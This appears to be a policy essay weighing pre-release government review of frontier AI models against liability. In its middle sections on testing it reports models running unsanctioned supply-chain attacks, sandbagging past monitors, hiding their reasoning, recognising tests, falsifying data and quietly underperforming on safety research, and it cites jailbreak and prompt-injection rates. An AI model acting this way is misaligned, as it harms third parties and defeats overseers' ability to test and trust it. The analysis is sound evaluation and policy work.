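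The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is based partly on a workshop of experts on drugs and AI. It finds that the FDA's methods translate best to finished products, because a regulator can check whether a hiring tool, for example, does what its seller claims. The range of harms an underlying model could cause may be impossible to identify in advance. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for these models. It would at least require developers to document their models and training data. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

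Both are partly right, because they address different harms. A check on the finished product makes more sense for hiring software, because whether it treats job applicants fairly depends on how an employer uses it. But a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital won't submit a product for approval, so only a check on the model can reduce that danger before release.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute also draw different lessons about funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory industry fees to pay for an independent regulator. When it wrote, the FDA had about 18,000 staff and a budget of $8 billion, 800 times CAISI's annual funding, although the FDA also regulates food and tobacco. The AI Now Institute warns that the FDA's fees give drug companies leverage, because the agency has to account to them for its budget. A fixed levy that developers couldn't renegotiate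 would probably avoid most of this problem.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's report also describes a problem called "predicate creep". Some medical devices get a shorter review because they resemble an approved device, and over several generations new devices become less like the original. The exemption for "similarly safe" models in the EU's code could have the same problem.

### Approval at several stages

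*Certified Safe* would put a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in charge of models that need more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The process has five phases:

1. Ideation: the developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computing power it expects to use.
2. Before training: the developer describes the design and safety measures, and predicts what the model will be able to do at various points. Training can't start without authorisation.
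3. Training: the regulator monitors progress, and the two sides agree on a certification basis and an experiment for each requirement.
4. Compliance: the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results before allowing release on stated conditions.
5. After release: monitoring continues, and the regulator can order a recall.

The plan gives developers a reason to predict accurately. A developer that overestimates its model has to pay for unnecessary precautions, and one that underestimates it risks a pause in training. The predictions also let the regulator see early when a model is surprising its developer.

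Early gates would also cover internal use and theft. But according to the proposal itself, a developer might use a model internally without permission, and nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for each. The proposal's threshold would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Under the proposal, a first version might require approval only before release and add the training gate later, which seems more realistic.

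The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA is much weaker once a drug is on sale, because it can no longer require good evidence before the company's first sale. *Certified Safe* therefore goes too far when it also argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is effectively an approval regulator.

### Can a model be tested like a drug?

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a hypothetical developer of software that guides a robotic arm to draw blood. The developer runs trials in 15 clinics with 50 patients each, aiming for 98% accuracy. If the software succeeded with 98% of the 750 patients, its true success rate would probably be between 97% and 99%. The regulator knows the task, the patients and what counts as success, whereas a general-purpose model has no single task or defined group of patients.

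A reviewer can partly get around this by testing for specific misuses named in advance. For example, a human uplift study could test whether a model helps a novice break into a defended company network. A set of such studies could support a decision about those dangers, but it couldn't show that the model is safe in general. The studies also wouldn't measure benefits, which the AI Now Institute thinks regulators should assess alongside safety. A regulator can accept serious side effects from a cancer drug because it knows how many patients the drug helps. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for all the uses of a new model before release.

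Drug regulators didn't start with good tests either, which weakens the objection that AI models can't be put through approval without them. In 1937 the law didn't require safety tests, and the maker of Elixir Sulfanilamide checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic solvent and killed more than 100 people. Once companies needed evidence to sell a drug, they paid for far more of it. The AI Now Institute credits this point to the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski and thinks the same could happen with AI. The chemical notices also support the argument, since manufacturers who could go ahead without test data mostly didn't supply any.

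A legal requirement can get research funded, but it can't guarantee that the research succeeds. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators benefited from advances in statistics and pharmacology that they hadn't caused. An AI regulator should therefore require evidence now about dangers that testers can already measure, such as hacking, and fund research on the others. If it demanded proof that a model would never deceive anyone, it would probably receive a long document that didn't prove it.

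### Which regime do the current AI schemes resemble?

The American scheme is most like merger review, because the government gets an early look for a limited time and the release then goes ahead unless officials intervene. But merger review has a published threshold, a legal duty to notify, and a judge who decides disputes, none of which Executive Order 14409 provides.

The administration has also rejected the drug model by name. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July that the administration wouldn't require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Yet the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 three weeks earlier had a precedent in the removal of drugs from the market under the 1906 act. In both cases, the law hadn't required any tests before sale.

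The EU's rules for AI models most closely resemble its product rules, since the developer assesses the model, hires outside evaluators and answers to the authorities afterwards. The main difference is that no public authority has to license those evaluators. China's filing system is the closest to drug approval, because a company must submit test results and wait for consent, although the tests mostly concern content.

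## How much can tests before release show?

A regulator can use test results only if they help predict what a model will do once people have it. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard that prediction can be. The institute ran them after an accident in July 2026, when agents took unauthorised action online in 10 of 122 test runs (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). It simulated difficult hacking tests in which a model seemed to have internet access, and counted how often the model attacked open-source software projects that weren't part of its task. These are called supply-chain attacks because they can reach everyone who uses the software.

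Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out full supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this activity. The figures therefore describe what the model attempts, not what the finished product would allow.

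UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) says that the institute tested Astra "before its public release", but the institute published the results on September 28, 25 days after the release. On release day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave an earlier result of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%, and said that the institute was still doing follow-up experiments. The institute later made the simulations more realistic, so some of the runs behind the 29.2% may have come after the release. The 12% that readers of the card saw on release day was less than half the later figure.

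OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order from UK AISI's. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they weren't supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, again without cyber safeguards. A reviewer who had only one of the two tests would have thought Astra either much better or much worse than Sol at staying within its task, depending on the test.

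Both tests may be right about the situations they covered. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) also reran the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, with one added sentence that put everything not listed out of bounds. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), so no single figure describes how the model behaves.

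### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may score badly because it lacks an ability, or because the testers ran out of time or money. Some of UK AISI's simulated runs reached their limit before the model finished, so Souly and colleagues treat their attack rates as minimums. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers usually look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but a model that can control what it writes there could hide those signs. OpenAI measured this control by giving models ordinary problems, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think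 about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer.

OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging. The company wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by the news site Transformer. These experiments show that Astra can hide an ability when instructed to, but not how often it does so unprompted. They still make a low score on a dangerous task weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than it was for earlier models.

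### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not last after release. Apollo found references to being evaluated in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

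A model can recognize a test without saying so, so a reviewer who counts only unprompted remarks may think recognition is falling when it is rising. UK AISI asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

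Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether researchers could use a model's internal activity to detect when it had recognized a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a "§" sign to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They used the sign to check three families of detection methods, and none was reliable. The model marked 99.7% of the questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, but only 5% of a standard set of harmful requests and 14.8% of real users' chats. For this model, the format of a question seems to have mattered more than whether it was really a test, though frontier models may use subtler clues.

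Other research has had more success with the easier problem of telling test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple detector could do this using the model's internal activity. But this doesn't show that a model recognised a particular test, or that it acted differently as a result. Findings differ on how much recognition changes behaviour, and some studies find only small effects.

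A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. Astra sometimes justified its attacks by arguing that the target was simulated, so it might have held back from a real one. But it also cited flaws in the simulation that didn't exist. In one run it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake. A model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation could do damage. OpenAI notes that before earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated.

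### What people add after release

Reviewers test a model with particular instructions and tools, but customers can change both. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales programs, and counted how often the models leaked data, made unauthorised purchases or caused other unintended harm. It ran the test with and without giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

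| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy is the default for OpenAI's users. If a reviewer had tested Sol only with the policy, and a business then built its own Sol agent without it, the agent could have made unauthorised transactions about five times as often as the review suggested. Astra depends on the policy much less, and this difference is a good reason to test a model both with and without it.

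The developer can change the product too. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question, so a review of the chatbot would provide little evidence about the agent.

### Rare failures and the limits of a clean result

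Suppose a reviewer runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, and at that rate a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

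| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate within the 95% limit | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Larger samples can reveal rarer behavior. Apollo ran a simulated research task 10,000 times with Astra, which falsified data in 17 runs. Apollo had run the same task only 100 times with Sol, which falsified data in 36 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

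Real trials are seldom independent. UK AISI ran each of its simulated scenarios five times, which is a sensible way to measure a model's consistency, but five runs of one scenario provide less information than five different scenarios. If a reviewer's 300 trials are 60 scenarios run five times each, and every scenario always turns out the same way, the reviewer effectively has only 60 trials and the limit is 4.9%. Questions written by the same person or AI model may also share blind spots that repeating the questions won't reveal.

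The calculation also assumes that future uses resemble the test, but a determined attacker will deliberately use prompts that don't. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard. A random sample of 300 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker can instead keep adjusting a prompt that nearly works and, once it works, reuse it and share it with others. The failure rate for those people may then be close to 100%, although it is still 0.001% for random prompts.

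OpenAI's results on prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an agent, show a milder version of this problem. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in the company's automated test. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. When the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its hacking competitions, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but the 99.79% average was a poor guide to what skilled attackers could do.

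Researchers can learn about failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model refused on the first try. They then looked at how the probability for the worst prompt grew as they added more prompts. In their method, the logarithm of that probability shrinks toward zero by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

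For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have an exponent of −2.25 and work about once in 180 tries, and the worst of 100,000 will work about once in 49. A reviewer could therefore forecast a serious weakness from a test in which every answer was harmless.

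Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to give a useful warning, but not to show that a model meets a limit of, say, 0.2%. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use later.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

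OpenAI has compared its forecasts with how its models behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used this method to forecast 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 and tested it on earlier releases. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

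OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that forecasts the rates of model behaviours by replaying real conversations. The method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases where it had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7. The method's median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Replaying real conversations also made the test much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of traditional tests.

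But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Williams and colleagues calculated that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people's habits will change.

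The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily. Outside reviewers also can't usually see private conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that this often means only the developer has the most informative evidence. Public chats are a reasonable substitute. Forecasts based on them were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private chats.

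The study compared forecasts with the frequency of bad replies, many of them fairly minor. Evidence about serious incidents is much thinner. In one relevant case, UK AISI tested Astra before its release and found no instances of it sabotaging safety research in simulations. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. The tasks were different, and underperforming isn't necessarily sabotage, so UK AISI's result may have been correct. But it would have been wrong to take that result as assurance that Astra would do its best on safety research.

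### Which claims can a review support?

A review can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear success is enough. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also disabled the cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the result doesn't show that a customer could break into a real company's network.

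Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts put the true success rate in that simulation above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Twelve failures would have been much less informative, because the true success rate could still have been as high as 22%. Deeper access and more time make a negative result more convincing, but somebody may still find a better method later.

A review can also show that a safeguard fails. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute's finding was therefore good evidence about the safeguards it tested, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the released version was fixed.

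CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 after the models were released, supports a similar conclusion. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. These results are strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but much weaker evidence that the American safeguards were good, since a serious attacker wouldn't stop at one common jailbreak.

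A review can't show that a safeguard will never be defeated. Thousands of hours of attacks before launch didn't uncover the technique that led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5. Reviewers can support only narrower claims, such as "four experts with full access to the safeguards found no universal jailbreak in 300 hours".

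## When is review before release worth its costs?

A government can examine a model before release, or wait and make the developer pay for any harm the model does. Waiting costs nothing if the model is harmless. Examining it first makes more sense if the harm could be enormous, or if the developer would probably never have to pay for it.

### Regulation or lawsuits?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four factors: what private parties and regulators each know about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

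Liability works well when a company knows more than the state, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them. Developers know their own models best, but intelligence agencies know more about how states attack networks, and nobody knows much about a failure that no test has triggered. On this criterion, liability suits ordinary faults but not hacking or weapons.

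A developer's ability to pay for harm matters most when the harm is very large. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of $200 billion in harm. It is worth $2 billion to society. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves the developer only $500 million on average, which is less than it costs. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists safety regulation and minimum asset requirements among the remedies. The largest AI companies could pay for a very expensive accident that a start-up couldn't. Considering only ability to pay, a small developer with a dangerous model needs review more than a large one does, but a revenue threshold would exempt the small developer.

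Insurance could fill part of the gap, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers are excluding more AI risks as losses mount, and it treats catastrophes as a separate problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers. Both would suffer equally from a catastrophe whoever caused it, so its cost doesn't affect either one's decision to deploy. Liability slows this race only if developers have to set aside a large sum before they deploy.

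Victims may also have nobody to sue. A hospital that criminals attack may never learn which model they used. If only one victim in ten can trace the attack, damages need to be ten times the harm to give developers the right incentive, and even fewer developers could pay that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that it is hard to attribute harm to AI even in health care, where a human directly supervises the AI. If nobody pays for failures, companies cut their spending on checking AI systems to the lowest feasible level, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026).

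Shavell (2012) shows that negligence law has a built-in advantage in running costs, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a reviewer has to examine harmless models too. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that they use up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Frontier releases are also few, so few reviews would be needed. If a reviewer with UK AISI's budget of about $80 million did only 20 reviews a year, each would cost $4 million, which is small compared with the possible cost of delay.

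Governments can use both review before release and liability for harm. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better, since regulators lack perfect information and some injurers escape paying. For frontier models, it makes sense to use review for rare, very large harms that are hard to trace, and lawsuits for most other harms.

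### What if developers are too optimistic?

Even a developer that would have to pay for all the harm may release a dangerous model because it thinks the model is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies this problem with a two-period economic model. In the first period, a developer can release its product to everyone or only to a limited group. The limited release may reveal how much the product harms other people. In the second, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the product. The economists assume that developers are more optimistic than society, that the regulator can't observe what developers believe, and that a release can be reversed.

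In a simplified example, each user gains $100 from an AI product. The product does either $20 or $280 of harm to other people per user, and the two are equally likely. The average harm is $150, so releasing the product to a million people would lose $50 million on average. A trial with 10,000 users would lose only $500,000 on average. If the trial reveals which kind of product it is, society can release the good one, for a gain of $80 million, and withdraw the bad one. The expected gain is $40 million, far more than the trial's expected loss.

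A developer that sees only a 10% chance of the bad outcome expects $46 of harm per user, so it would release the product to everyone immediately, even knowing it would have to pay for all the harm. A tax in advance could correct this if the regulator adjusted it to the developer's beliefs, but developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less. In the economists' model, the regulator can achieve the best possible result by requiring a limited trial when uncertainty is high, then approving or forbidding the full release, while liability and ordinary taxes can't achieve it.

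That strong result depends on generous assumptions. The model defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is too pessimistic would block good products and still count as right. The model also leaves out political pressure and industry influence, though Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that influence and compliance costs could be serious problems. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor approval was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best result. Both versions support mandatory testing but differ on what should accompany it.

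If a release can't be reversed, the regulator in the 2026 model can only allow it or forbid it. Publishing an AI model's weights is such a release, but a developer could first offer the AI model on its own servers for a month. The developer would learn how people use it, though not what they could do by fine-tuning it.

### A simple test of costs and benefits

A review is worth having if its expected benefit is greater than the expected cost of delay and mistaken refusals:

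p × s × H > d × c + (1 − p) × f × B

Here p is the chance that the model is harmful, s is the chance that the review catches a harmful model, and H is the net loss avoided when it does. The delay lasts d days and costs c per day, f is the chance that the reviewer blocks a harmless model, and B is the benefit lost when that happens.

With the invented numbers in the table, the expected benefit of review is 1% × 50% × $50 billion, or $250 million. Delay costs $150 million and wrongful blocks cost $49.5 million, for a total of $199.5 million. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost by $50.5 million. If the review catches only 30% of harmful models instead of 50%, the benefit falls to $150 million, which is less than the cost.

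| Input | Assumed value | The review stops being worthwhile when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a harmful model | 1% | below about 0.8% |
| s, chance of catching it | 50% | below about 40% |
| H, loss avoided | $50 billion | below about $40 billion |
| d, delay | 30 days | above about 40 days |
| c, cost of a day's delay | $5 million | above about $6.7 million |
| f, rate of wrongful blocks | 5% | above about 10% |
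| B, benefit lost by a wrongful block | $1 billion | above about $2 billion |

The most important inputs are p and H, because nobody knows either to within a factor of ten. The benefit is $25 million if p is 0.1% and $1.25 billion if p is 5%. ARI and its allies cited the wave of agent incidents in the summer of 2026, along with whistleblowers' accounts, as grounds for mandatory evaluation. The incidents make it harder to believe that p is tiny, although several happened too early for a review just before release to prevent them.

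The catch rate is uncertain too, because nobody knows how many flaws outside testers have missed. H should also exclude any loss the developer would have prevented without the review.

Most of the revenue that a developer loses by delaying a release isn't a loss to society, because customers can keep using an older model or switch to a rival's. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from a model loses about $27 million for each day it waits, or about $820 million over 30 days. The cost to society is only the extra value of the new model over the days that review adds. If the reviewer works while the developer is finishing its own tests, the added delay, d, may be close to zero, and the review would be worthwhile even if it caught just 10% of harmful models.

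### Delays to useful tools

Critics have a good historical argument about delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recalls that the FDA approved the first beta blocker three years after Europe did, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article cites estimates that attribute thousands of deaths a year to such delays. It also points out that officials get blamed when a drug does harm but not when patients die waiting for one, which makes them too cautious. AI models often last only 10 to 15 months before being replaced, so a 30-day delay uses up 7% to 10% of a model's useful life, which is a real loss but far less serious than a ten-year delay.

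The case for review is harder to judge when people need the tool for defence. When the government asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI complained that the process kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, yet the White House opposed expanding access to 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Even with access restricted, a few unauthorised users got into the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Defense One (2026) reported that some federal agencies, which hackers target heavily, might not have had clear guidance on Mythos or consistent access to it. Poor communication caused part of that problem,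 so better organisation could help without ending review.

Whether restricting a model helps depends on who can get a similar one elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, about 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no equivalent, so an immediate release would help a larger share of the defenders. But it would also help petty criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model.

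Giving selected defenders the model first is an obvious compromise, but they need time to use it. In Commey's model, the chance that a defender is ready before both the public release and a sophisticated attacker's substitute is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put the model to use, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so an average defender needs almost five months. A 30-day head start then works only about 18% of the time, and a six-month one about 60%. A month may be enough to test a model but far too short to repair a hospital's computers.

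Commey also compared four ways of releasing a model across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they change a lot with the assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when the range of inputs was narrower and 32.3% when it was wider. The analysis is most useful for showing a reviewer what to measure, namely how fast each group could find a substitute for the AI model and how fast it could put the AI model to use.

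### Does review help large companies?

*Out of Control* argues that paperwork favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. If preparing for a review costs $2 million, that is 0.004% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $20 million. The smaller company may also have only one product to sell while it waits.

This matters less at the frontier, where training a model costs far more than $2 million, than for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model and ends up just above the trigger. The government could pay for those companies' reviews, or run quick tests first and require nothing more if no problems appear. Either would be better than exempting every small developer, because a small developer could pay so little after a disaster.

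The American experience in June doesn't show large companies benefiting. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government-controlled delays were "hugely bearish" for investors in AI companies. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, credited rapid progress partly to developers constantly overtaking each other. Developers can still do that if they all have to wait the same 30 days, but officials who delay one company for two months and another not at all may decide which is ahead.

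### Political misuse

Critics of review can point to a real case of a government punishing an AI developer. On March 24, 2026, a federal court in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The court found that the purpose was to punish Anthropic for refusing a contract, not to protect national security. Meanwhile, the NSA was using Anthropic's model. The ruling was preliminary, but it is the strongest evidence for the critics, because a government with the power to stop releases could do much more damage to a company it disliked.

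The government also seems to have treated developers unevenly in June. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5-Cyber model while export controls were blocking Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). One test can't show that the two models were equally dangerous, and their safeguards may have differed. But the White House didn't explain the unequal treatment when Axios asked.

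Supporters of review can reply that all this happened without a review law. Officials used contracts and export controls, and they would keep those powers if Congress rejected review. A law with published criteria, written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge would leave officials less room for revenge than they have now, although one that let them refuse a release for any "national security" reason would leave them more. The evidence of political misuse is therefore a good argument against broad discretion but a weaker one against review itself.

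### Foreign and open-weight models

Reviewing American models does little good if criminals can download an equally capable foreign one. In June, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese models as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity. It also reported that use of open Chinese models had surged, though it linked the surge to users trying to cut costs, not to the release delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, suggests that open models still trail the best closed ones by about half a year.

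Review is less valuable, but not worthless, if an equivalent open model appears six months later. Suppose a harmful model would do $50 billion of damage spread evenly over two years. Blocking it would prevent only the first six months of damage, or $12.5 billion. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected benefit falls to $62.5 million and the 30-day review fails the test. If defenders use those six months to fix their systems, the benefit could be much larger.

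Critics also fear that review would let China catch up. A 30-day review shortens a lead in released products by 30 days, but developers can keep training their next model while they wait. A long series of unpredictable delays would be more serious, because developers would earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next.

Open weights need a separate calculation because nobody can recall them. If a developer can shut down a harmful hosted model quickly enough to limit the damage to $10 billion, review prevents an expected loss of only $50 million. If the same model would do $50 billion of damage as downloadable weights, review prevents an expected loss of $250 million. With these numbers, a 30-day review is worthwhile only for the open release, yet the American framework reportedly covers just closed models.

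However, open models have benefits that a reviewer may undervalue. Hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to an outside company, and independent programmers can use them to fix software that no large developer maintains. These benefits count in both c and B. The best rule would probably be to review only open models that exceed a danger threshold and let developers publish the rest without waiting. No such rule can stop a foreign developer from publishing weights abroad, but governments could still test those weights after release and warn the organisations most at risk.

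### False reassurance

A model that passes a review may still be dangerous, and its users may take fewer precautions because it passed. In the worked example, the chance that a harmful model passes is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. If false confidence raises the damage from such a model by $10 billion, the expected cost is $50 million, which is almost as much as the review's net benefit.

Nobody has measured how much less careful users become after a model passes review, but the risk is another reason for UK AISI's refusal to call any model "safe". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recommends repeating tests whenever a model gets new tools or more autonomy. That would reduce false confidence, but each repeated test that holds up an update also adds to the losses from delay.

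### Would a lighter review be better?

Even critics accept some government involvement. Out of Control supports voluntary testing, shared standards, quick responses to specific threats and early access for cyber defenders. A compulsory review can also be much lighter than one that requires 30 days of tests and then an official's permission. The table compares five designs, using the same invented values for p, H, c and B as before.

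| Design | Catch rate | Delay | Wrongful blocks | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review with power to refuse | 50% | 30 days | 5% | $250 million | $199.5 million | $50.5 million |
| Short clock | 40% | 14 days | 5% | $200 million | $119.5 million | $80.5 million |
| Default release unless a judge agrees to a block | 45% | 30 days | 1% | $225 million | $159.9 million | $65.1 million |
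| Short clock, default release and only a few risks | 35% | 14 days | 1% | $175 million | $79.9 million | $95.1 million |
| Three days of quick tests, then a full review if they raise an alarm | 40% | 3 days for all, 30 more for some | 5% of harmless models in full review | $200 million | $36 million | $164 million |

The catch rates in the table are guesses, and a shorter review might catch fewer harmful models than they imply. But a 14-day review with a 5% rate of wrongful blocks would be worthwhile if it caught at least 24% of harmful models. Allowing release by default when the review period ends helps mainly by reducing wrongful blocks, and also prevents an underfunded agency from stopping releases by doing nothing. The review period should pause while evidence is missing, as it does in merger review.

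Limiting the review to a few risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, makes it faster and leaves less room for political demands. But a review this narrow would miss a model that behaves dishonestly or acts without permission, so the list of risks needs regular revision.

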